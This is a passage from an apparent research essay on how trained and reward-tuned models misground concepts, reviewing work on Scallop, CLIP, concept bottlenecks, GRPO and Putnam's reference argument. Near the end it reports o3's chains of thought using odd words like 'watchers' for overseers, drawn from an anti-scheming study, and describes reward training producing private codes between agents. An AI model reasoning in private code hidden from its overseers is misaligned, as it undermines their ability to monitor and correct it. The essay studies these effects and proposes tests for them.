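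The sample also excludes every question that both systems answered correctly, where Scallop's concepts may have been much better. Gemini scored 76% on CLUTRR and 76.5% on CLEVR, so at most about a quarter of the questions in either task could qualify for the sample. On Leaf, between 41% and 60% qualified, based on the overall scores.

The figures therefore show only that, where Scallop beat Gemini, it rarely identified all the concepts correctly. They don't measure Scallop's concept accuracy across the whole test. They also don't show that Gemini's concepts were generally right, since the team reports no equivalent check on questions that only Gemini got right. In a CLEVR example, each system misjudged the size of an object. Scallop misjudged a sphere that the program ignored for that question, while Gemini misjudged a cube that the answer depended on. Scallop was luckier in which object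 it misjudged, but its concepts were not clearly worse than Gemini's.

The Leaf figure should be treated with even more caution. The dataset has no labels for edge, shape or texture, so Stein and colleagues paid ten people to judge whether Scallop's descriptions were correct. For each property, the researchers chose 15 leaves on which Scallop and Gemini disagreed.

| Property | Judgements that Scallop was wrong | Agreement between people (Cohen's kappa) |
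|---|---|---|
| Edge | 58.8% | 0.32 |
| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. People agreed only modestly about edges and shapes, and hardly at all about texture, which Stein and colleagues conclude can't be judged reliably from the photos. Rejecting Scallop's answer also didn't imply accepting Gemini's, because a leaf can have one of several shapes and both models could be wrong. The 16% matches the product of the acceptance rates for Scallop's edges and shapes (41.2% × 40.0%), so it seems to leave out texture and treat the other two judgements as independent.

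Still, the examples suggest what the trained network may have learned. For one leaf that looks smooth-edged, Scallop output a finely toothed edge, which the program needed to identify the species. For a folded leaf that looks oblong, it output the elliptical shape typical of the species. Both descriptions may be true of the plant even though the photo doesn't show them. The extractor could be recognising the species by other cues and then outputting whatever properties lead the program to it. That would resemble the XOR shortcut in which the extractor computes the answer itself, making the logic redundant.

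The July 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues misdescribes this result. It presents symbol hallucination as language models inventing poorly grounded symbols when prompted for concepts and programs. In the original experiments, the network that hallucinated was trained on the task, and the programs were fixed in advance. Stein and colleagues recommended prompted foundation models as the alternative. They include an example of ChatGPT writing faulty code for a CLEVR question, but the answer was wrong too. Their findings on symbol hallucination are therefore not evidence that language models have concept shortcuts.

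### Pretrained models also get basic concepts wrong

Marconato and colleagues make a better supported point when they cite other work showing that foundation models can fail to identify simple visual concepts. Much of that work concerns concept bottleneck models. These also extract named concepts before giving an answer, but their inference layer is usually a weighted sum learned from data instead of a rule written in advance. Developers used to train the models to extract concepts using labels from human experts. Many now save money by taking the labels from a vision-language model, which relates images to text.

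In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (April 2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues compared such labels with human ones. In each cell below, the first number is precision, the percentage of reported concepts that were present, and the second is recall, the percentage of concepts present that the model reported.

| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA-Phi3 |
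|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated 3D shapes | 32 / 30 | 18 / 64 | 13 / 13 |
| Celebrity faces | 58 / 65 | 56 / 54 | 69 / 67 |
| Birds | 53 / 58 | 97 / 90 | 92 / 66 |

The models did worst on what seem the easiest concepts, the colours and shapes of simple objects. About 14% of the concept labels for those images are positive, so LLaVA-Phi3's precision of 13% is roughly what random guessing would achieve. Yet two of the three models labelled details of birds' bills and feathers with over 90% precision. Debole and colleagues doubt that the colours themselves were the problem and suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data. If they are right, a model may have an ordinary concept of "red" and still fail to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of picture.

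Poor concepts didn't always produce poor answers. The preprint reports concept scores here too, but some are so low that they would mean the models ranked images worse than chance. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, May 2026) retested the same methods and found mostly much higher scores. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the table uses the newer figures to compare a model trained on expert labels with a label-free model, which learns its concepts from CLIP's scores. Answers have an F1 score out of 100. The concept score, also out of 100, is the chance that the model ranks an image containing the concept above one without it, so 50 is guessing.

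| Images | Answers, expert labels | Answers, CLIP scores | Concepts, expert labels | Concepts, CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 99 | 96 | 99 | 72 |
| Celebrity faces | 96 | 99 | 93 | 68 |
| Birds | 69 | 67 | 97 | 45 |
| Skin lesions | 68 | 51 | 91 | 56 |

On the bird images, the label-free model named the species almost as well as the expert-labelled one, although its concept predictions were no better than guesses. Its explanation would therefore list features that had little to do with the bird in the image.

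The 2026 paper also suggests that the problem lies partly in how CLIP's representations are linked to the words for the concepts. A method that identifies concepts by how well CLIP matches an image to text had a concept F1 score of 56 on the 3D shapes. The paper's new method, which uses 340 human-labelled images to learn what each concept looks like in CLIP's internal representation, scored 91. A network trained from scratch with the same number of labelled images scored 77, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. CLIP's representation seems to separate many of these shapes and colours well enough, but the written description of a concept often fails to pick out the right part of it. As with the few labelled bits in the XOR task, a small number of labelled examples helps a lot when the extractor already has useful structure.

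CLIP makes a different kind of mistake when a concept fits the subject of a picture but isn't visible in it. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with concepts such as an animal's tail. It compared the average score CLIP gave the concept's name across three groups of images: a class that normally has a tail, with the tail visible; the same class with the tail not visible; and another class that has no tail.

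On ImageNet, CLIP's average score was 19.35 with the concept visible, 19.18 for the same class without it, and 14.82 for the other class. The score therefore differed by more than 4 points between classes, but by less than 0.2 between images with and without the concept. In 40% of comparisons on ImageNet and on pictures of monuments, the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it. On birds it was 50%, the rate expected by chance. CLIP's score for "tail" seems to reflect whether the picture shows a kind of animal that has a tail.

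CLIP dates from 2021 and only scores how well text matches an image. More capable models that could discuss an image also made basic errors, at least in early 2025. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 100 Bongard problems. In each problem, six diagrams on the left share a property that the six on the right lack, and the model has to state the rule that separates them. In the February 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o1 solved 43, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25 each. One problem that no model solved had shapes on the right of the frame in one group and on the left in the other. Some models proposed rules about curved lines or symmetry.

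A model might fail these puzzles because it doesn't see the property or because it doesn't think of the rule. When Wüst and colleagues gave o1 ten possible rules to choose from, its score rose to 91, so it could then match most rules to the diagrams. But when they gave models the correct pair of concepts and asked which applied to each diagram, the models still made mistakes, so at least some of the difficulty was in recognising the concepts.

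These results are a poor guide to what the best models can do in October 2026. The models in the Bongard study have much stronger successors, and Debole and colleagues' 2026 retest still took its automatic labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO. The weakness of older models still matters wherever developers keep using them. Debole and colleagues noted in 2025 that larger models might label concepts better, but that concept bottleneck models don't typically use them because they are expensive to run.

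### Is the error a shortcut?

A misread colour and a misgrounded "red light" both put the wrong concept into a chain of reasoning. They differ in whether the wrong concept hurts the model's performance on its task. One way to test this is to replace the reported concepts with the true ones, keep the inference layer unchanged, and check whether the answer changes.

If a wrong answer becomes right, the model made a recognition error that hurt its performance, as when GPT-4o misreads a digit in a sum. Many such errors will show up in an accuracy score, and training on the task would tend to correct them. Better perception should reduce them too, which is one reason to expect scale to help.

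If the answer was right and stays right, the error made no difference to the task. Reasoning shortcuts are errors of this kind. An occasional mistake can look the same in a single case, as when Scallop misjudged the sphere that the program ignored, so it takes many cases to tell the two apart.

If correcting a false concept makes a right answer wrong, the program needed the false concept, as with the invented son in CLUTRR. In such cases, training on answers rewards the error. A linguistic prior can decide between two groundings that fit the answers equally well, but if enough examples reward the false one, even a strong prior would only delay the shift to it.

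Most of the mistakes by pretrained models described here are recognition errors. In the Bongard study, for example, applying the wrong one of two concepts to a diagram counted as a wrong answer, so nothing rewarded the mistake. Such mistakes are evidence that pretrained models don't always use words as people do, but they don't show a model reasoning successfully over concepts that differ from ours.

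The label-free concept bottleneck model is a mixed case because it learns its concepts by imitating CLIP but learns its inference layer from the task's answers. The answers therefore don't cause mismatches between the concepts and their names, but the inference layer learns to use whatever information the badly named concepts carry. If the inference rule were fixed, CLIP's mistakes would probably have produced many wrong answers, which would have made them easy to notice. Because the rule is learned, the model can answer well while giving a misleading explanation, even though no one trained its extractor to produce one.

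CLIP's response to a missing tail could be a shortcut learned in pretraining as well as a recognition error. CLIP learned by matching images to captions, and a caption that mentions a tail usually accompanies an animal that has one, so responding to the animal instead of the tail may have worked well. A developer who uses the model would then inherit the shortcut. Kazmierczak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that every shortcut begins with task-specific training.

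Swapping the extractor is a limited test of the analogy because it changes two things at once. It introduces pretrained word meanings, and it also removes the usual cause of reasoning shortcuts, since prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and the task's answers can't reshape its concepts. We therefore can't tell which change made the difference. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning the foundation model through the same program, using only final answers, and checking its concepts before and after. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could bring back the problems they found in trained systems. They expect a capable starting model to limit the damage, but they tested only prompting.

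## Can reward training detach words from their ordinary meanings?

Stein and colleagues only prompted their foundation models. Developers of reasoning models also train them on whether their answers are right. This brings back training on answers alone, the condition that produces reasoning shortcuts. Such training can shift a model away from the linguistic prior it acquired in pretraining.

### How outcome-reward training works

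In outcome-reward training, a model writes a chain of thought and an answer to a question with a known solution, and a program checks the answer. A correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the training algorithm gives each response a score called its advantage:

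advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that every word in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a driving model sees a pedestrian crossing under a green light and writes, "The light is red, so the car should stop." The decision is right, so training also makes the false sentence about the light more likely. A response that mentioned the pedestrian would have received the same reward. Yoon and colleagues also sorted the steps in a sample of reasoning about images and found that only 31.4% extracted something from the picture. The other steps drew inferences from earlier text, so most of what the reward reinforces doesn't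 describe the picture.

### What the penalty does

Many training recipes include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability that the trained model gives each response y, written π(y), with the probability that the starting model gave it, π₀(y). The aim is to maximise

Σ π(y)·R(y) − λ · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

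The first sum is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, differentiate with respect to each probability and set the result to zero. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which brings in a constant, μ:

R(y) − λ · [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / λ )

This short proof appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), but *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control theory from the 2000s, which language model researchers later largely rediscovered.

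Now suppose a model can use either the intended grounding of a word or a misgrounding, and the choice affects what it writes. Dividing one probability by the other gives

odds of the misgrounding after training = odds before training × exp( Δ / λ )

where Δ is the misgrounding's average reward minus that of the intended grounding. If the two earn the same, the odds stay where pretraining left them, as they do for the Bayesian learner described earlier. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, add that weakening the penalty doesn't change this. They see it as a defect, because they want models to produce a variety of good answers and a rare good answer stays rare. For a word's ordinary meaning, the same property is a protection.

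The protection weakens quickly once the misgrounding receives more reward than the intended grounding. The table uses a λ of 0.05 and a starting model that favours the intended grounding by 1000 to 1.

| Reward advantage of the misgrounding (Δ) | exp(Δ/λ) | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1000 to 1 for the intended grounding |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 135 to 1 for the intended grounding |
| 0.2 | 55 | 18 to 1 for the intended grounding |
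| 0.35 | 1,097 | About even |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 22 to 1 for the misgrounding |

The break-even point is λ × ln(1000), or about 0.35. With rewards of 0 and 1, the misgrounding would have to raise accuracy by about 35 percentage points to break even, and few misgroundings are likely to help that much. But λ is often far smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty, and at that value the break-even point is 0.007, or less than one percentage point.

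Training can also weaken the penalty by moving its reference point. In one experiment in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), Ye, Jiang and colleagues trained a model in four segments and reset the reference at each restart. If every segment reached its optimum, the exponentials would multiply, so four segments at λ = 0.05 would have the same effect as one at 0.0125. The break-even advantage would fall from 0.35 to about 0.09.

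The calculation assumes that the model uses one grounding for every question. If the model could switch groundings between questions, Δ would be 1 wherever only the misgrounding led to the right answer. At λ = 0.05, the odds on those questions would be about 485,000 to 1 in favor of the misgrounding, despite the strong prior against it.

The penalty also covers only the text the model writes in response to training questions. If a model's internal concept of a red light came to include pedestrians, but the probabilities of its responses to those questions didn't change, the KL divergence would be zero. The penalty would also be zero for any change that appeared only in other situations.

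### Training without the penalty

Some recipes drop the penalty altogether, including DAPO, a successor to GRPO, and PEARL, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*. Without a penalty, even a tiny reward advantage decides the outcome if training goes on long enough, and the prior mainly affects how long that takes.

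Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that improves its average reward in very small steps. For any two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of their odds changes at the rate

pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. If the only outcomes are an intended grounding and a misgrounding with probability p, the rate at which the misgrounding gains is 2p(1 − p)Δ. It is positive whenever Δ is positive, so the misgrounding always catches up in the end, but it is very small when p is small. Starting from odds of 1000 to 1 against it, the misgrounding takes about 70 times as long to draw level as it does from 10 to 1. An actual training run might finish first. A model that writes only a handful of responses to each question might also never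 produce the misgrounding, in which case it can't earn a reward for it.

If the two groundings earn the same reward and some other responses earn less, both groundings have the same positive a. The more likely one gains on the other at the rate (pᵢ − pⱼ)·a. Training without a penalty would therefore strengthen the ordinary meaning in the neutral case, while training with a penalty would only preserve it. Sinha and colleagues say their equation also holds with a KL penalty, but they derive it for the reward alone. A penalty adds another term, which is why the optimum derived above keeps the original odds.

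Experiments also suggest that reward training changes a model no more than the new task requires. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry and tool use, using GRPO without a penalty. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers supplied by someone else. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained model had moved less from its starting point and had kept almost all its performance on unrelated tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to the source of the training text, because a model that learns only from its own responses shifts probability among responses it already tends to write.

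One of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests closely resembles a task with reasoning shortcuts. A small network labels a handwritten digit, and any label of the same parity counts as correct, so calling a 4 an 8 earns the full reward. Each of the ten digits has five acceptable labels, which gives 5^10, or almost 9.8 million, ways to label the digits with a perfect score. Reward training ended closer to the starting network than supervised training on an arbitrary choice of acceptable labels. But the network forgot even less than with reward training when the team calculated which acceptable labels were closest to its existing outputs and trained it on those. The team measured forgetting by accuracy on pictures of clothing, so the experiment is better evidence about whether the network kept old skills than about how it labeled the digits.

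A preference for nearby solutions protects ordinary meanings only when a nearby solution earns the highest reward. If the misgrounding earns more than the intended grounding, the nearest solution with the highest reward is misgrounded.

### Right answers about pictures

Vision-language models make it easier to test whether reward training affects concepts, because researchers can check descriptions against the picture. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model with GRPO and sorted its mistakes on WeMath, a set of maths problems with diagrams, into perception errors and reasoning errors. Reasoning errors fell substantially, while perception errors barely changed. The team concludes that the model learns to reason plausibly from a false view of the picture because its final answer is correct.

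The result doesn't establish that reward training detaches words from their ordinary meanings. Zhang and colleagues classified only failures, so their count leaves out correct answers that rest on false perceptions. It also doesn't show that training made perception worse. Their appendix provides some evidence against a widespread shortcut, because the model was much more likely to solve a problem when it correctly answered simple questions about the picture. That link should be weaker if false perceptions often led to right answers. Most of these perception mistakes look like recognition errors.

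PEARL, the team's proposed remedy, acts as a kind of anchor by separately rewarding the model for answering short questions about the picture, such as the value of a label or the number of objects. GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of these questions for each problem. If the model gets none of them right, the algorithm skips the training step on the main problem, and if it gets few right, the step is smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average score over six benchmarks was 40.1 before training, 44.2 after GRPO and 47.9 after PEARL.

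However, the model answers PEARL's checklist separately from the main problem, so nothing compares its checklist answers with its chain of thought. A model could report on the checklist that a light is green, call it red in its reasoning, and still earn both rewards.

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Perceval, which checks the reasoning itself. A second model compares each statement about the picture with the picture and marks the false ones. For the marked words, the algorithm lowers the advantage from A to A − α·|A|, where α is between 0 and 1. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this improved on GRPO by about 4% on visual search tasks, 3% on maths and charts, and 1% on other perception-heavy tasks.

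The formula doesn't directly discourage a false statement that leads to a right answer, which is the case that matters for shortcuts. When a response reaches the right answer, A is normally positive, and the adjusted value, A(1 − α), can't fall below zero, so training can at most stop encouraging the statement. The method also depends on the second model's concepts. That model's training examples came from a strong vision-language model, so a misgrounding that the two models shared could pass the check.

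Ye and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a model trained on pictures learns from them at all. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems for 100 steps of GRPO. Some runs included the real diagrams, while others replaced them with a caption or a blank grey image, or left them out. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained over the starting model, which scored 17.5% with the real diagrams and 9.0% with grey images.

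| What the model saw in training | Gain, real diagram in the test | Gain, grey image in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| No image | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 1.4 |

A model trained without diagrams achieved more than half of the improvement. With 7 billion parameters, the share rose to 78%. All the versions still needed the diagram in the test, so they had probably become better at using what they could already see.

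The team then tested perception directly with pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question, such as the x-coordinate of a named point, but the point is in a different place in each. The model must answer correctly for both plots, so an answer that ignores the picture never scores. After 100 training steps on the real geometry diagrams, accuracy on these pairs had risen by 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

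In two longer runs of 400 steps, which also trained the part of the model that processes images, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy on the pairs of plots fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The results don't separate the effects of the longer training from those of changing the image-processing part. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary training on real diagrams raised accuracy on the pairs by 3.5 points, so rewarding answers doesn't always cause a loss.

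Some errors were consistent across runs. Three runs trained on grey images each lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the starting model had solved, and the lost pairs overlapped heavily. In 40 cases all three runs misread the same plot, and in 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer. For 29 of the 39, at least one run trained on real diagrams also gave that answer. This looks more like a tendency that training brought out than random damage. But it isn't a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, because there is no evidence that the misreadings helped the models solve geometry problems.

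Ye and colleagues also improved perception with the same kind of reward by changing the questions. In their new tasks, the model might have to give the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot without being told which point that is. Guessing rarely worked, since the starting model got only 0.3% right without the picture. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps raised its accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Its accuracy at finding named points also rose, from 76.8% to 94.8% on the pairs, although it had never trained on that type of question.

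When each training picture had a caption containing the answer next to it, the model earned just as much reward but learned much less. After 30 steps, its score for finding the right point had risen by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 without the caption. In the odds formula, the new tasks gave a large reward advantage to looking at the picture, and the caption removed most of that advantage. A training mix with only one-third new tasks still gave more than 80% of the improvement from using them alone, and it kept accuracy on ordinary questions at about the starting level.

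### When the reasoning text changes

It is harder to tell from text alone whether a word has lost its meaning. A model may have changed its wording, for example by writing "crimson" wherever it used to write "red". A reader with a short glossary could undo this, as with the renamings in the XOR task. A change of meaning is more serious, as when the model still writes "red" but now also uses it for pedestrians. In other cases, the meaning of the text does not affect the answer.

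Each possibility needs a different test. If only the wording has changed, replacing every "crimson" with "red" should not affect the answers. To detect a change of meaning, researchers can vary the situation and see when the word appears, as Ye and colleagues did with their paired plots. To find out whether the text contributes to the answer, they can swap it for text about another problem.

Older work on communicating agents found that both wording and meaning changed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. Both agents began with ordinary translation training. They were then rewarded for the German result, and the English in the middle drifted away from normal English even as the agents communicated more successfully. The best remedy combined a constraint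 that kept the English fluent with one that tied it to a matching image. A penalty for unusual text resembles the fluency constraint, so it could still allow a fluent sentence that conveys the wrong thing.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished drift in grammar from drift in meaning. They also described a subtler problem, where two agents trained together come to use ordinary sentences in their own way. These systems were tiny by current standards, and training let both agents adapt to each other. A reasoning model has a similar opportunity, because it both writes and uses its chain of thought. The old experiments show that reward training can produce a private code, but not how likely this is in a model with a far stronger linguistic prior.

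*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning text needs to have its usual meaning. The team trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The models learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before each answer. These lines recorded which squares the algorithm had found and which it had finished examining, so a program could check every step. In a second version of the training data, the team paired each maze and its correct path with the steps for a different maze.

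The unrelated steps worked at least as well overall. On mazes like those in its training data, one model solved 79.9% after training on the right steps, 83.3% after training on steps from other mazes, and only 10.0% after training on answers alone. On another kind of maze, the scores were 56.2% with the right steps and 89.1% with unrelated ones. The extra text helped, but not by describing the maze being solved. Writing it may give the network more computation before it answers.

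These models had no linguistic prior, so the swapped steps don't show a word losing an established meaning. The next stage comes closer because the team took models that had learned the right steps and trained them further with GRPO, rewarding only the path. One of the two models kept its steps valid in over 90% of the mazes it solved, among the kinds it could handle. The other model's steps became much less reliable as its answers improved. The last two columns show the share of mazes solved multiplied by the share of those with valid steps.

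| Maze type | Solved, before → after | Steps valid when solved, before → after | Solved with valid steps, before | Solved with valid steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 46% | 39% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% → 91.2% | 85.2% → 45.7% | 53% | 42% |
| Wilson | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 36% | 33% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% → 68.8% | 93.0% → 49.9% | 41% | 34% |
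| Depth-first | 19.9% → 27.9% | 85.4% → 50.5% | 17% | 14% |

Reward training had weakened a connection between text and maze that the model had learned earlier. Some of the decline could have come from the model solving harder mazes, where it makes more mistakes, but not all of it, because the share of all mazes solved with valid steps also fell for every type. But a single illegal step makes even a long list invalid, so many of the invalid lists could still be mostly right. The figures therefore don't imply that the words for "found" and "examined" had taken on new meanings.

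The clearest examples of odd wording in a large reasoning model come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. In the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3, words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" appear unusually often, sometimes in sentences that make little sense in ordinary English. "Watchers" often seems to refer to people who might be overseeing the model. If so, this is mostly a change of wording that is fairly easy to understand. Other passages repeat the same few words in strings with no obvious interpretation. Those words could have a private meaning or be filler that doesn't affect the answer.

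The excerpts don't show which explanation is right, or whether reward training caused the habit. To test the explanations, researchers could edit a chain of thought and let the model continue from there. They could replace "watchers" with "overseers" throughout, and delete the repeated strings or replace them with strings from unrelated problems. If no change to the strings affected the answers, the strings probably had no private meaning that mattered to the result. If the answers did change, researchers would still need to vary the situations the model was reasoning about to find out what the words had come to mean.

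## Does an open vocabulary prevent misgrounding or only make it harder to define?

Someone who wonders what "watchers" means in o3's chains of thought can't look it up in a list of the model's concepts, as they could for a neuro-symbolic predictor. A language model can use any word, coin new ones, and use one word in several senses. This might make misgroundings rarer, because each word has to fit with so many others. Or it might only make it harder to say what counts as one.

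### Why nobody can write down the count

Marconato and colleagues' formula for counting shortcuts requires one finite list of concepts. The list limits the number of possible maps and identifies the intended one, the identity map.

If a model can always coin another word, there is no final list of concepts and so no definite number of possible maps between them. With a fixed vocabulary, the number is large but definite. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations, so there are 1,024^1,024 possible maps, a number with more than 3,000 digits. An eleventh concept more than doubles the number of digits.

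Losing the identity map is a more serious problem. Suppose people describe a street using "pedestrian" and "red light", but the model has a single concept, "hazard", that fires for either, so the car always stops when it should. Whether "hazard" is misgrounded depends on how people translate it. The grounding is perfect if they take it to mean "pedestrian or red light", and the model merely lacks a distinction, but if they take it to mean "pedestrian", the model has a shortcut. An identity map can't match two concepts to one, so someone has to choose the translation before anyone can count errors.

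Marconato and colleagues call the case where learned and true concepts belong to different spaces "open and so far unexplored". They point out that the inference layer would also differ from the true one, since it would take different inputs. They expect shortcuts to become more common here but don't prove it.

Words with several senses are another difficulty. The formula assumes that a given scene always produces the same report, but "light" means different things in "the light is red" and "the traffic is light". A model could ground one sense correctly and the other wrongly. Treating each sense as a separate concept would help only if somebody had already listed the senses.

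Researchers can still count errors for a few chosen words by fixing the prompt and checking which labelled scenes the model applies each word to. This restores a finite vocabulary, but the result covers only those words in that prompt.

### How other words constrain a word

The driving rule uses "pedestrian" once, while English uses it alongside shoes, pavements, age, injuries and legal rights. A model whose "pedestrian" also covered red lights would have trouble with the definition "a person travelling on foot", with the German translation *Fußgänger* (literally "foot-goer"), and with any story in which a pedestrian ties a shoelace. Each of these uses tests the grounding, much like an extra task in multi-task learning.

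If a misgrounding had a 90% chance of surviving each such test, and the tests were independent, it would have about a one in 38,000 chance of surviving 100 of them. But the tests may not be independent. If "person", "foot" and "shoelace" all changed their meanings to match, the misgrounding could survive every test.

### Moving every referent at once

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that such a coordinated change is always possible. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet "A cat is on a mat" remains true in exactly the same circumstances as before. He shuffles all the objects in the world one-to-one and applies the same shuffle to what every name refers to and what every predicate is true of.

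For example, a street might contain Ann, who is walking, a red traffic light, and a tree taller than both. The shuffle maps Ann to the light, the light to the tree, and the tree to Ann.

| Expression | Intended referent | Referent after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | The light |
| "The light" | The light | The tree |
| "The tree" | The tree | Ann |
| "Walks" | Ann | The light |
| "Is red" | The light | The tree |
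| "Is taller than" | Tree over light, tree over Ann, light over Ann | Ann over tree, Ann over light, tree over light |

"Ann walks" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to the light and "walks" is now true of the light. "The tree is taller than Ann" is also still true, because "the tree" now refers to Ann, "Ann" refers to the light, and the new "taller than" relation includes that pair. "The light walks" is still false. In general, if σ is the shuffle, an object a belongs to the set P exactly when σ(a) belongs to σ(P). Longer sentences built with "not", "and", "some" or "every" depend only on these simple facts, so they keep their truth values too.

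Three objects allow 3! = 6 arrangements, five of them unintended. Ten objects allow 3,628,799 unintended ones. Adding true sentences about the same objects rules out none of the unintended arrangements, because shuffling the objects also reinterprets every word in the new sentences. Definitions, paraphrases and translations don't help either, since they are also sentences.

The same trick fails in the small task where the answer is 2·C1 + C2, which has no shortcuts. A model that swaps the two concepts gets some answers wrong because the training data fixes the answers. Putnam's shuffle moves everything, including whatever would have served as the answers. Marconato and colleagues describe a related condition from Takemura and colleagues: a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two concept values never turns one fitting map into another, though meeting this condition doesn't guarantee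 that the task has none.

Putnam's argument shows that consistent text, however much of it there is, can't fix reference by itself. The argument applies to people's sentences as much as to a model's, so it doesn't show that models are worse off than people.

### What could hold the referents in place

One candidate is a connection to the world. Suppose the model receives a camera feed and says "Ann" when Ann steps into view. If a name refers to whatever prompts the model to say it, "Ann" can no longer refer to the light. Fixing one name leaves two of the six arrangements, and fixing a second leaves only the intended one.

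Putnam expected this reply. He argued that adding that "Ann" refers to whatever causes people to say "Ann" only adds another sentence, and the shuffle can reinterpret "causes" as well. David Lewis answered in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that Putnam had confused a theory of reference with the thing the theory describes. If causes fix reference, they do so whether or not anyone has written a sentence about them. Lewis's answer seems right for a self-driving car, because the camera sends images to the network however anyone interprets the word "camera".

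But a camera supplies only a limited number of tested scenes. A concept that fires for pedestrians in those scenes, and for red lights in some untested kind of fog, fits the tested scenes as well as the intended concept does. Lewis had a second reply for cases like this, based on his 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals". He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really resemble each other. When several properties fit people's use of a word, the more natural one is a better candidate for its referent, so "pedestrian" is preferable to "pedestrian, or red light in fog".

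It is less clear that "pedestrian" is a more natural candidate than "human being on the road". In traffic law, a person pushing a bicycle often counts as a pedestrian while a person riding one doesn't, and there is no obvious natural boundary between the two. For legal and social categories, the most natural candidate may not be the one people intend.

Lewis's view is also about what a word refers to, which can differ from what a model applies it to. If a model says "pedestrian" in response to red lights in fog, Lewis could say that it is making a false claim about pedestrians in ordinary English, not a true claim in a private language. Putnam's earlier work allows a similar response. He couldn't tell elms from beeches, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on speakers who could. A model might borrow its reference from people in the same way. In either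 case, the word would have the right referent, but the ambulance would still drive on. Predicting that a model will *use* the word correctly requires the further claim that training favours natural properties, which is an empirical question about networks.

### Do definitions and use agree?

The argument that other words constrain a word also assumes that a model's different uses of the word depend on each other. If a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, the definition does little to constrain the application. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy.

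"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. This definition is close to that of a reasoning shortcut, with the keystone questions in place of the training data.

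The team used definitions as the keystone and asked seven models to define every concept. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. They misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing, and failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

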